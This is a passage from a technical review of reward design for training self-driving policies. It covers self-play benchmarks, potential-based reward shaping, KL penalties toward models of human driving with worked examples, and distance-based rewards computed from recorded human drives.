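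Qiu and colleagues removed several components in turn to measure their effect. Removing the changing weights and the denser late-stage traffic together lowered the success rate to 83.9 per cent. They don't report a test without the smoothness penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

The evaluation of PHASE assessed realism by using another network to turn simulated and real trajectories into lists of numbers, then comparing their distributions. PHASE was closer to real highway driving than IDM, a car-following formula, by 13 per cent on one measure and 20 per cent on another. IDM is a weak baseline because it contains no steering, and the comparison includes no imitation-trained model. The result supports the claim that elaborate rewards improve on such a formula, but it does not show how close they come to a model of human driving.

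### Driving among strangers

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark for measuring how much self-play policies depend on habits that only their own copies share. The planner under test controls one car, and the other cars are controlled in one of eight ways. These include IDM, replay, the imitation model SMART, copies of a self-play policy, and self-play drivers with aggressive, normal or cautious reward weights.

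The scenes come from Waymo recordings, with 1,000 chosen at random and 1,000 chosen for features such as crossing paths, dense traffic and narrow margins. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score depends on lane alignment, centring and comfort. The self-play policy under test learned from a simple reward for goals, collisions and leaving the road. In the interactive scenes, the scores out of 100 were:

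| Planner | Among copies of the self-play policy | Among IDM cars | Among SMART cars | Among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |

The self-play policy does best among copies of itself. It loses 22 per cent of its score among IDM cars, but this is weak evidence of overfitting, because the two planners that had never trained with those copies also lose 17 per cent, which suggests that IDM traffic is harder. The SMART column is stronger evidence of overfitting, because there the self-play policy loses 19 per cent while PDM-Closed gains 5 per cent.

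Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved during a training run of 100 billion steps. When the policy drove among copies of itself, its at-fault collision rate stayed near zero throughout the run. Among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the rate was about ten times higher and did not steadily improve with more training. Adding comfort and lane terms to the reward widened the gap between the two rates.

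In the interactive scenes, the self-play policy still scored highest of the three with every kind of traffic, though its lead over SMART nearly vanished when the other cars were replayed. PDM-Closed beat it with every kind of traffic in the random scenes, where routine driving seldom required the negotiation that the policy had learned through self-play.

Distelzweig and colleagues did not test GIGAFLOW, so these results do not refute it. They consider its randomised reward weights an effective remedy, but one that requires enormous training runs. GIGAFLOW's benchmark scores support this view, because the benchmarks used rule-based traffic that it had never trained with. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* also reports that the gains of its self-play method persist in replayed traffic and among policies from separate training runs. The replay test is the more demanding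 of the two, because policies trained by the same method may behave alike.

Self-play is not essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compares training in which the policy controls one car with training in which it also controls up to ten others, and finds no consistent advantage for self-play across six tests.

### Labour, brittleness and the human ceiling

Critics are largely right that hand-written rewards are laborious. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their reward as minimalistic, but it has a dozen randomised settings, and they tuned parts of the system by automated search. Distelzweig and colleagues observe that even when the weights are randomised, someone must choose their ranges. *SHRED* (2026), which extends self-play without demonstrations to pedestrians and cyclists, specifies separate rewards for each type of road user. CaRL is the best counterexample, although its short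 formula also depends on a list of infractions and soft penalties.

Other results suggest that these policies can be brittle. The simple-reward policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained scored 67 on Val14 in reactive traffic, nearly 27 points below GIGAFLOW. Its comfort score was 39 out of 100, compared with 96 for GIGAFLOW. The two systems differ in scale and much else, so the reward cannot explain the whole gap. Reward weights can also have unintended effects. The cautious driver in BehaviorBench collided slightly more often than the normal one, apparently because its hesitation caused conflicts.

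*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach, with the aim of deployment in Tartu. The resulting models performed worse than the original, but this was not a strict replication because the training process differed in major ways.

The reward-only baselines in studies of human-referenced policies, including the one used by Cornelisse and colleagues, are usually much simpler than GIGAFLOW. Beating them therefore does not show that a human-referenced policy would beat the best pure reinforcement learning.

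Pure reinforcement learning avoids limits that a reference can impose. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation losses tie a policy to the recorded behaviour and keep self-play from exploring beyond it. *CaRL* similarly argues that rewards computed from rule-based planners count the planner's mistakes as correct. Training without demonstrations also works where recordings are scarce, as with rare highway conflicts.

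The argument that staying close to human driving limits performance is persuasive for collisions, where people leave room for improvement. It carries little weight for naturalness, because human behaviour is the standard. Chang and colleagues warn that a reward-maximising policy may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people, and a low collision rate among simulated cars does not rule out either problem.

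In BehaviorBench, a richer reward closes only part of this gap. On the 2024 WOSAC realism score, the simple-reward policy gets 0.64 in the interactive scenes. The policies with richer, randomised rewards get between 0.65 and 0.68, about the same as IDM. SMART, which learned from human drives, gets 0.74, and the recordings themselves get 0.80.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest two ways human data could still be used. One is to combine self-play with recorded scenes. The other, which relies less on recordings, is to train without them and then choose the reward weights that bring the finished policy closest to an ideal recorded driver.

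## What a deviation penalty does to the best policy

The GIGAFLOW developers suggest choosing among finished policies by comparing them with a recorded driver, which keeps human data out of training. Using a reference during training means adding a term to the reward or the loss. Some added terms only speed up learning, while others change which policy is best. A term meant to make driving more human has to change which policy is best, because a reward for safe arrival alone does not favour human driving.

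### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer picks any function $\Phi$, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each state $s$ (a full description of the situation). Whenever the car moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

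$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the return. Over a whole drive almost everything cancels, because each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero in the state that ends the drive, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy doesn't affect where the car starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal.

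The result holds only if the potential depends on the state but not on the action, and the shaping term uses the same $\gamma$ as the return. The potential must also be zero at the end of the drive or, if the drive never ends, stay bounded so that its discounted value shrinks to zero. Without discounting, every policy must also be certain to reach an end state. In a recorded drive, the human's position depends on the time as well as the scene. For this case, the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give a version of the shaping term whose potential changes over time, $\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s)$.

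Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of added reward has the same guarantee. Klassen illustrates the danger with an experiment from 1998, in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. If the reward had been based on a potential, the cyclist would have lost as much reward riding away as it gained riding back, so a full circle would have earned nothing.

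### What a distance penalty changes

Let $d(s)$ be the distance in metres between the car and the recorded human driver at the same moment. A plain distance penalty subtracts $w\,d(s)$ from the reward at every step, where $w$ is the penalty weight. The potential-based version uses the potential $\Phi(s)=-w\,d(s)$.

Suppose the car moves out by one metre to pass a parked van, stays there for 20 steps and moves back. Without discounting, the plain penalty lowers its total reward by $20w$, because the penalty adds up over the whole path. The potential-based version subtracts $w$ when the car moves out and adds it back when the car returns, so the total doesn't change.

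A potential built from a human drive therefore cannot make the best policy more human, though it may help training find that policy. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, rewarding upright posture, a set body height and symmetrical joints either directly or through potentials. They trained ten policies each way. Learning was only marginally faster with potentials, but it was much less sensitive to the choice of reward weights. Jeon and colleagues also warn that with direct rewards for tracking a reference, a policy can overfit to the reference at the expense of the intended task.

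Jeon and colleagues also departed from the theorem by setting $\gamma$ to 1 in the shaping term, because they found that discounting there made learning unstable. They kept $\gamma=0.99$ in the rest of the training, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. With $\gamma=0.99$ in the shaping term as well, a car that stays one metre from the human would receive $(1-\gamma)w=0.01w$ at each step, a small reward for keeping its distance, although these amounts balance out over a complete drive.

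When the task reward leaves driving style open, the penalty is meant to change the best policy. Suppose the human's route has a return of 0.90, and a faster route has a return of 1.00 but a total deviation of 0.5. A plain penalty with weight $w$ lowers the faster route's return to $1.00-0.5w$ and leaves the human's at 0.90. The faster route is therefore still best when $w$ is below 0.2, and the human's route is best when $w$ is above 0.2. If the car can also choose routes in between, the best route usually moves towards the human's more gradually as $w$ increases.

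A distance penalty is the same for a safer route and an impatient one if both are equally far from the recorded route, so the calculation would not change if the extra 0.10 came from avoiding a risk that the recorded driver took.

### Penalising unlikely actions

A learned model of human driving gives a probability for every action, so a penalty can compare whole distributions. Let $\pi(a)$ be the policy's probability of action $a$ in some situation and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ the reference's. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

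$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping them gives a different number. Researchers call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but not always consistently, so this report names them by their order. The formula above is the *policy-first* penalty, and $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is the *reference-first* penalty. Chang and colleagues use the policy-first form, and Cornelisse and colleagues use the reference-first form.

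Let $Q(a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$, and treat it as fixed for now. The best policy under a policy-first penalty with weight $\beta$ maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), a paper on language models, solves the same problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

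$$Q(a)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

and rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

The best policy is thus the reference, reweighted towards actions with higher returns. A second proof, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits to Levine (2018), rewrites the objective as $\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. For any other policy, the objective is below its maximum by $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes.

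Suppose a car can squeeze through a narrow gap, with $Q=1.0$, or yield, with $Q=0.9$. The human reference squeezes 2 per cent of the time and yields 98 per cent. The odds of squeezing are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{squeeze})}{\pi^*(\text{yield})}=\frac{0.02}{0.98}\;e^{(1.0-0.9)/\beta}$$

At $\beta=0.1$ the exponential is $e$, about 2.7, and the policy squeezes about 5 per cent of the time. At $\beta=0.01$ it is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the policy squeezes more than 99 per cent of the time. The policy squeezes half the time at $\beta\approx0.026$. At $\beta=0.1$, always squeezing would fall 0.29 short of the best attainable value, and always yielding about 0.005 short.

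### Reversing the penalty

The reference-first penalty leads to another solution. The policy now maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Writing $\mu$ for the multiplier, the derivative condition is $Q(a)+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi(a)=\mu$, so

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\mu-Q(a)}$$

for every action the reference sometimes takes. The number $\mu$ exceeds the return of each of these actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With more than a few actions it has no simple formula. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), which applies this penalty to planning by simulated search, finds the solution with Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated approximation.

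That paper also interprets the condition intuitively, scoring each action by its return plus a bonus that grows as the policy uses the action less often than the reference does. At the optimum, all the scores are equal. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) had shown that a common search rule approximates this solution, with a penalty weight that shrinks as the search runs more simulations.

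For the narrow gap at $\beta=0.1$, the condition is

$$\frac{0.002}{\mu-1.0}+\frac{0.098}{\mu-0.9}=1$$

which gives $\mu\approx1.014$ and a 14 per cent probability of squeezing. The probabilities of squeezing at three penalty weights are:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Policy-first | Reference-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 14.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 90.2% |

A heavy penalty keeps the policy near the reference under either form. With a light penalty, the reference-first form preserves more of the human habit of yielding. At $\beta=0.01$, the probability of yielding is still nearly 10 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent under the policy-first form.

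### Which errors each direction tolerates

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the policy-first penalty counts only actions to which the policy gives some probability. Dropping a human habit therefore adds little penalty. If people pass a parked van half the time and wait behind it half the time, a policy that always waits incurs a penalty of only $\beta\log2$, or about $0.69\beta$. The penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability, however small, to an action that people never take.

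The reference-first penalty has the opposite bias. A policy that never passes the van incurs an infinite penalty. If a policy gives 10 per cent of its probability to an action that people never take, and divides the rest as people do, the penalty is only $0.11\beta$. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses this direction so that the policy keeps the likely actions of the model it started from but can add new ones that another city requires.

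Because the reference-first form tends to keep the reference's actions, it also keeps the reference's mistakes. Suppose an imperfect model of human driving drifts off the road 5 per cent of the time, and the return is −1 for drifting and +1 for staying on. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy-first form makes drifting extremely rare. The reference-first form leaves it at 0.24 per cent, or about once every 42 seconds if the same choice came up ten times a second. Always taking the most probable action after training would remove these errors, but also the variety that a realism score rewards.

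The closed-form solution shows that if passing and waiting have equal returns, the best policy under either penalty copies the human fifty-fifty split exactly. So although researchers often describe the policy-first penalty as *mode-seeking*, it does not always make a policy settle on one of several common behaviours.

The two penalties lead to different policies when the network cannot represent such a split. If the policy must be a single bell curve over steering angles, the policy-first penalty favours a narrow curve around one behaviour. The reference-first penalty favours a wide curve that covers both behaviours and the angles in between, which may point the car at the van. Dividing the steering range into separate bins, as Cornelisse and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

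Which direction works better also depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the policy-first direction worked better for language models solving mathematics problems, and suggests that the reference-first direction kept the model's choices more random than was useful. This is weak evidence about driving, because mathematics has no equivalent of blending in with traffic.

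### The cost when the reference is wrong

Suppose a child runs into the road. Braking is worth +1 and carrying on is worth −1, but emergency braking is rare in the training data and the reference gives it a probability of only 1 per cent. Under the policy-first penalty with $\beta=0.5$, the odds of braking are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\;e^{(1-(-1))/0.5}=0.0101\times e^{4}\approx0.55$$

so the policy brakes only about 36 per cent of the time. This is the best policy for that objective, and more training would not improve it. A car that always took its most probable action would not brake at all.

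At the same weight, the reference-first penalty gives a 75 per cent chance of braking. If the reference never braked, the policy-first penalty would give zero at any weight, while the reference-first penalty would still give 75 per cent. The reference-first penalty is therefore safer when the reference lacks a necessary action, but less safe when the reference includes a harmful one.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for language models that a KL penalty on the whole policy, in either direction, keeps the best achievable probability of a correct answer strictly below 1. The proof splits the divergence into one part that compares how often the policy and the reference are correct, and others that compare how each divides its probability among the correct options and among the incorrect ones.

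The only part of the penalty that keeps the learned policy from always acting correctly is the part that compares how often it and the reference policy are correct. A penalty only on how the learned policy divides its probability among correct actions would let the car brake every time it should and still brake the way people do. But that requires knowing in advance which actions are correct, and driving data rarely come with such labels.

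A well-chosen weight can make the loss small, because differences in style usually affect the return much less than differences in safety. In these examples, squeezing gains 0.1 and braking gains 2. Under the policy-first penalty, with any weight from 0.11 to 0.21, the policy squeezes less than 5 per cent of the time and brakes more than 99 per cent of the time. No weight achieves both under the reference-first penalty, because braking 99 per cent of the time requires $\beta$ of about 0.02, and at that weight the policy squeezes about 80 per cent of the time.

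These weights do not transfer directly to real systems. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses a weight of 0.08, but it first rescales each action's estimated advantage over the average to a standard spread, so the weight is relative to that spread, not to the original reward.

### Log-likelihood rewards

Another way to use a model of human driving is to add $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ to the reward for each action taken, where $\alpha$ is a weight. Chang and colleagues do this in addition to their KL penalty. Without the KL penalty, the best policy always takes the action with the highest $Q(a)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$. In the narrow-gap example, it always squeezes if $\alpha$ is below about 0.026 and always yields above that.

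Reinforcement learning systems often add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. The entropy is $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. If the bonus has the same weight as the log-likelihood reward, the two combine into a KL penalty:

$$\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)+\alpha H(\pi)=-\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This holds only if the weights match. If the entropy bonus is much smaller, the policy behaves almost as it would with the log-likelihood reward alone.

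Combining a log-likelihood reward of weight $\alpha$ with a policy-first penalty of weight $\beta$ changes the one-step optimum to

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

The exponent exceeds 1, so the policy takes common human actions more often than people do, and rare ones less often. With equal weights and equal returns, an action that people take 2 per cent of the time would fall to about 0.04 per cent.

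Distance penalties fit the same scheme. If the reference is a normal distribution centered on the recorded position with standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood of a position at distance $d$ from it is a constant minus $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A penalty on squared distance is therefore equivalent to a log-likelihood reward under the assumption that people seldom stray far from the one recorded drive.

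### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

The closed-form solutions treat $Q$ as fixed, but a penalty in the reward also changes $Q$, which then includes the penalties that the car will incur later. For the policy-first penalty, the value of being in situation $s$ becomes

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

which is the best attainable value from the one-step problem. It is high only if the situation offers an action that is both good and reasonably familiar.

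Unlike a penalty in the reward, a penalty in the PPO loss does not count later deviations against the early actions that make them necessary, because the returns PPO uses to evaluate actions contain only the task reward.

Suppose human drivers choose each of two lanes half the time. The left lane has a task return of 1.00 and the right lane 0.90. One second after entering the left lane, the car can avoid a crash only by making a manoeuvre that the reference gives a probability of 1 per cent. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for that manoeuvre is $0.1\times\log100=0.46$, or 0.42 after ten steps of discounting at 0.99. If the penalty is in the reward, the left lane's value falls to 0.58 and the policy chooses it about 4 per cent of the time. If the penalty is in the loss instead, its value stays at 1.00 and the policy chooses it 73 per cent of the time.

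A practical advantage of the loss is that the divergence can be computed exactly. Chang and colleagues do this by summing over all 200 possible actions, whereas a penalty in the reward usually relies on the one action the car took. The usual estimate from that action, $\log\pi(a)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$, is noisy and can be negative even though the divergence never is.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* adds up later deviations from the reference to judge earlier choices in language models, and finds that an estimate that can be negative works better than one that cannot. An estimate that is always positive penalizes every choice, even one that brings the model closer to the reference than its alternatives do.

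A policy that accounts for future reward can also learn to avoid places where human behaviour varies, or to end the drive early. With a fixed set of actions, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is never positive, so even a policy that copies people perfectly loses reward wherever their behaviour varies, as it might at a busy junction. An equal entropy bonus would cancel this effect, but only if it is also part of the reward. PPO normally puts the bonus in the loss, where it keeps the current choice varied but does not make up for reward lost later in the drive.

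## Rewards computed from recorded human drives

A reward can be computed directly from one recorded human drive, and it is higher the closer the policy stays to the human's position and speed. Alternatively, a second network trained on many recordings can estimate how human the policy's driving looks, and that estimate becomes the reward. This compares the policy with human driving in general rather than with one particular drive.

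### Matching a driver's speed and position

Car following is the simplest case, because the policy controls only the car's speed. In 2018, Zhu, Wang and Wang used a reward for matching recorded speed and spacing. A reward for speed alone would not correct spacing errors that have already built up. Suppose the policy drives 0.5 m/s slower than the human for ten seconds and then matches the human's speed exactly. The speed reward returns to its maximum, although the car is still 5 m too far behind the vehicle in front. A reward for spacing stays lower until the car makes up that distance.

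In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks*, Emuna, Borowsky and Biess (2020) added steering. They built a simulated 4.7 km two-lane circuit with 17 barricades, and four people each drove it eight times with a steering wheel and pedals. Two had trouble staying in their lane. The researchers kept only the data of one steadier driver, so the reference is one person's driving on this circuit.

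From this driver's laps they estimated the average speed and the average *track position*, the signed distance from the centre line, at every point along the circuit. They also estimated how much each varied from lap to lap. Their first reward uses only the averages:

$$R=\bar V_h-|\bar V_h-V|-20\,|\bar D_h-D|-100\,|\Delta\psi|-10\,|\Delta\tau|$$

Here $V$ and $D$ are the policy's speed and track position, and $\bar V_h$ and $\bar D_h$ are the human averages at the same place. The last two terms discourage sudden changes in steering ($\psi$) and pedal input ($\tau$), and use no human data. If the car hits a barricade, leaves the road, drops below 5 km/h or drives the wrong way, the reward is −100 and the episode ends.

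The reward compares the two drivers at the same place rather than the same moment, so a car running two seconds late loses no reward if it drives at the human's speed. Because the barricades don't react to the car, the human's path stays reasonable whatever the policy does, which makes the comparison easy.

The trained policy reproduced the human's track position well but drove too fast, even after up to five days of training. Emuna and colleagues suspect this is because the policy's view is limited to 300 m. Two bends can give the policy identical inputs even if one hides a barricade, while a human can look past the bend and slow down. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

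Their second reward was meant to reproduce the human's variability too. They drew 100 random speed and position curves from the estimated distributions and scored each episode against one of them, chosen at random. The resulting policy matched the spread of human driving better, but it is not obvious why. The policy does not receive the chosen curve as input, and the average distance to a set of curves is smallest at their median, so the reward on its own is still highest on average for a single line. However, with random targets, small departures from that line lower the average reward less where the human varied more. The entropy bonus in the training loss may then have kept the policy's actions more varied in those places. They also gave this policy a more flexible distribution over actions, which they credit with part of the improvement.

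On a new road with a different arrangement of barricades, the second policy avoided them all and performed better than the first. On another road, 3.14 km long with three other arrangements, it failed where barricades stood on sharp bends, a combination missing from its training. When a conference audience watched a video of the human and the policy, only about 40 per cent correctly picked out the human. This is one of the field's few direct human judgements of naturalness, but it rests on one video and an audience of unstated size.

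### DriveMLP's distance reward

City traffic is harder, because other road users move and the right action depends on them. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small network on about 270,000 nuPlan scenes of 15 seconds each. Their reward compares the car with the recorded human at the same moment:

$$r_t=0.7\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{3}\,\frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t+\epsilon}\right)+0.3\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{4}\,|v_t-v_t^*|\right)$$

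Here $\delta_t$ is the distance between the car and the human, $\kappa_t$ is how far the human moved since the previous step, $v_t$ and $v_t^*$ are the speeds of the car and the human in metres per second, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A perfect match earns a reward of 1. The reward has no term for progress or reaching a goal, so it needs no penalty weight to balance the task against matching the human.

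Dividing by the human's step length roughly converts distance into delay. On a steady drive, a car running three steps late is three step lengths behind, so its position factor is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, at any speed. This scaling suits errors along the road, where the same timing error covers more metres at higher speed. It suits sideways errors less well because lanes do not widen in proportion to speed. Driving one lane over therefore lowers the position factor less on a fast road than on a slow one.

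When the human is standing still, the step length is zero, so the position term almost vanishes unless the car has stopped in exactly the same spot. The speed term still rewards the car for standing still.

An episode ends early, with a penalty of 1, in three cases:

- the car leaves the drivable area;
- it overlaps another road user or an obstacle;
- it reverses or goes more than twice as fast as the human, while the human is moving faster than 1 m/s.

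The third rule is meant to catch large departures from the recorded drive, but as specified it checks only speed. A car that stops while the human drives on never triggers the rule and just receives less and less reward.

### Why the reward needs log replay

The human's recorded position is a sensible target only while the traffic matches what the human faced. Suppose the human waited for a van to pass before turning. In log replay, the van passes at the same moment in every run, so waiting is still right. In reactive traffic, the van might slow down and let the policy turn first. The recording would still show the human waiting, so the reward would penalise the policy for taking a good gap.

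Canevaro and colleagues train only among replayed vehicles because they regard the reward as undefined in reactive traffic. Ending episodes early serves the same purpose by stopping training in situations that the recording no longer fits. The drawback is that during training the policy never encounters a driver who responds to it.

This drawback is smaller than one might expect. On Val14 in reactive traffic, DriveMLP scores 86.5, while the same researchers measured 82.0 for the human recordings, which cannot respond to the other cars.

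### One network, four ways of training

The clearest evidence for the distance reward comes from training the same network in four ways. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) learns its reward by training a second network to tell the policy's driving from the human's. The combination of cloning and reinforcement learning alternates the two kinds of update, as in BC-SAC. The Val14 scores were:

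| Training method | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 |
| AIRL | 51.74 | 58.74 |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 77.19 | 78.05 |
| Distance reward | 90.38 | 86.51 |

The 54-point gap over cloning in reactive traffic overstates the benefit, because this cloned policy is unusually weak. PlanTF, an imitation planner with a more elaborate network and training procedure, scores 77.0. In a more informative test, the researchers retrained the input networks of three established imitation planners with the distance reward. Scores in reactive traffic rose by 1.3 points for PlanTF, 5.3 for PLUTO and 3.3 for Diffusion Planner. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the researchers also changed what the networks output and dropped some of their original training objectives.

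The network's size mattered much less than how it was trained. With the distance reward, a version with 112,000 parameters scored 82.2, and versions larger than DriveMLP's 2.3 million parameters scored no higher than DriveMLP. Versions trained by behavior cloning stayed near 30 at every size.

When the policy received the car's own speed, acceleration and steering as inputs, the distance-reward version improved from 78.8 to 90.4 in non-reactive traffic, while the cloned version got slightly worse. This difference helps to explain why training in closed loop matters. People rarely change course from one moment to the next, so a cloned policy can predict the next human action quite well by continuing whatever the car is already doing. In closed loop, this prolongs the policy's own mistakes. A policy rewarded for where the car ends up has to use the same inputs to correct them.

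### Which parts of the reward matter

Canevaro and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the reward and the episode rules one at a time:

| Version | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 90.38 | 86.51 |
| No speed term | 87.44 | 84.92 |
| Inverse distance instead of an exponential | 84.87 | 82.74 |
| Raw distance, not normalised | 50.49 | 47.58 |
| Episode continues after leaving the road | 80.76 | 78.67 |
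| Episode continues after a collision | 80.08 | 79.14 |
| Episode continues after a large speed deviation | 86.92 | 84.11 |

Using the raw distance as a penalty, as Peng and colleagues do in their work on traffic simulation, reduces performance by far the most. Canevaro and colleagues attribute this drop to unstable training. The rule for ending episodes may also contribute. Unlike the exponential reward, a raw distance penalty is negative at almost every step, so ending the episode prevents further penalties. With the discount factor of 0.7 that DriveMLP uses, a car that stays $\delta$ metres from the human's position accumulates a total penalty of about $\delta/(1-0.7)$. Ignoring the speed term, this exceeds the one-point penalty for crashing when $\delta$ is more than about 30 cm. A policy that drives imperfectly could then get a higher total reward by crashing immediately.

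The last three rows qualify the claim that the reward needs no traffic rules. Letting episodes continue after collisions or after leaving the road lowers the score by seven or eight points in reactive traffic, more than removing the speed term does. Canevaro and colleagues argue that the rules for ending episodes only mark where the recording stops being a valid guide. That fairly describes their purpose, but the rules also add information that the distance term lacks. A position half a metre from the human's line may be on empty road or against the side of a parked car, and the distance term scores both the same.

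The method is less sensitive to other settings. Changing all three constants in the reward lowered the reactive score by less than a point. Mini-batches from 128 to 2,048 steps gave scores between 82.5 and 86.5, without the collapse that larger mini-batches caused with Roach's reward. How often the policy acts matters more. DriveMLP chooses one action per second in training and ten per second in testing. Training with two actions per second lowered the reactive score to 82.3, and one action every two seconds lowered it to 77.6.

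### Noise, harder scenes and missing rivals

To test recovery from small errors, the researchers added random noise to the steering and acceleration commands. Under strong noise, DriveMLP still scored above 82 in reactive traffic, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40, even though half of its training data consisted of artificially disturbed examples. Policies apparently learn to recover better from the errors they make during training than from disturbances chosen in advance. However, the test covers only errors in carrying out an action and gives little evidence about unfamiliar situations.

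DriveMLP's advantage shrinks or disappears on some other tests. Test14 is another set of nuPlan scenes, and InterPlan modifies nuPlan scenes to create rare and difficult interactions. Flow Planner and PLUTO, like Diffusion Planner, learn by imitation.

| Planner | Test14, non-reactive | Test14, reactive | InterPlan, 80 scenes | InterPlan, 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMLP | 86.38 | 87.06 | 37.07 | 58.43 |
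| PLUTO | 89.90 | 78.62 | 49.27 | 58.47 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.19 | 82.93 | 24.71 | 52.90 |
| Flow Planner | 89.88 | 82.93 | 36.59 | 61.82 |

On Test14, DriveMLP scores highest in reactive traffic and lowest in non-reactive traffic, even though it trained only in non-reactive traffic. On InterPlan, it scores well below PLUTO on the smaller set and below Flow Planner on the larger one. PLUTO also receives lane centre lines as input, which may help it in the unusual scenes.

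Canevaro and colleagues leave planners trained on traffic-rule rewards out of their comparison. One of these, CaRL, scores 90.6 on Val14 in reactive traffic, four points more than DriveMLP. The omission makes sense in a study of imitation, but the distance reward therefore leads only among planners that learn from human drives. A short reward for progress without infractions works better for achieving a high nuPlan score.

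The stronger reason to use human drives is naturalness, but the support for it is thin because the evaluation relies on nuPlan scores, which are weak evidence of natural driving. On comfort, DriveMLP scores 88.1 in reactive traffic and 87.4 in non-reactive traffic, compared with 89.4 and 92.5 for Diffusion Planner. DriveMLP's failures include swinging into the oncoming lane on a turn, missing a usable gap at a junction and braking late. The results establish that a recorded drive is a good training signal, but they don't show how humanlike the resulting policy's driving looks.

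### Inferring what the driver was optimising

A distance reward treats the human's exact position as the goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead looks for a reward function under which the human's driving would be a good choice. In Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, the driver is not a trained policy but a planner that generates many possible drives and picks one. Its reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the lane centre:

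$$R=-\sum_i\theta_i f_i$$

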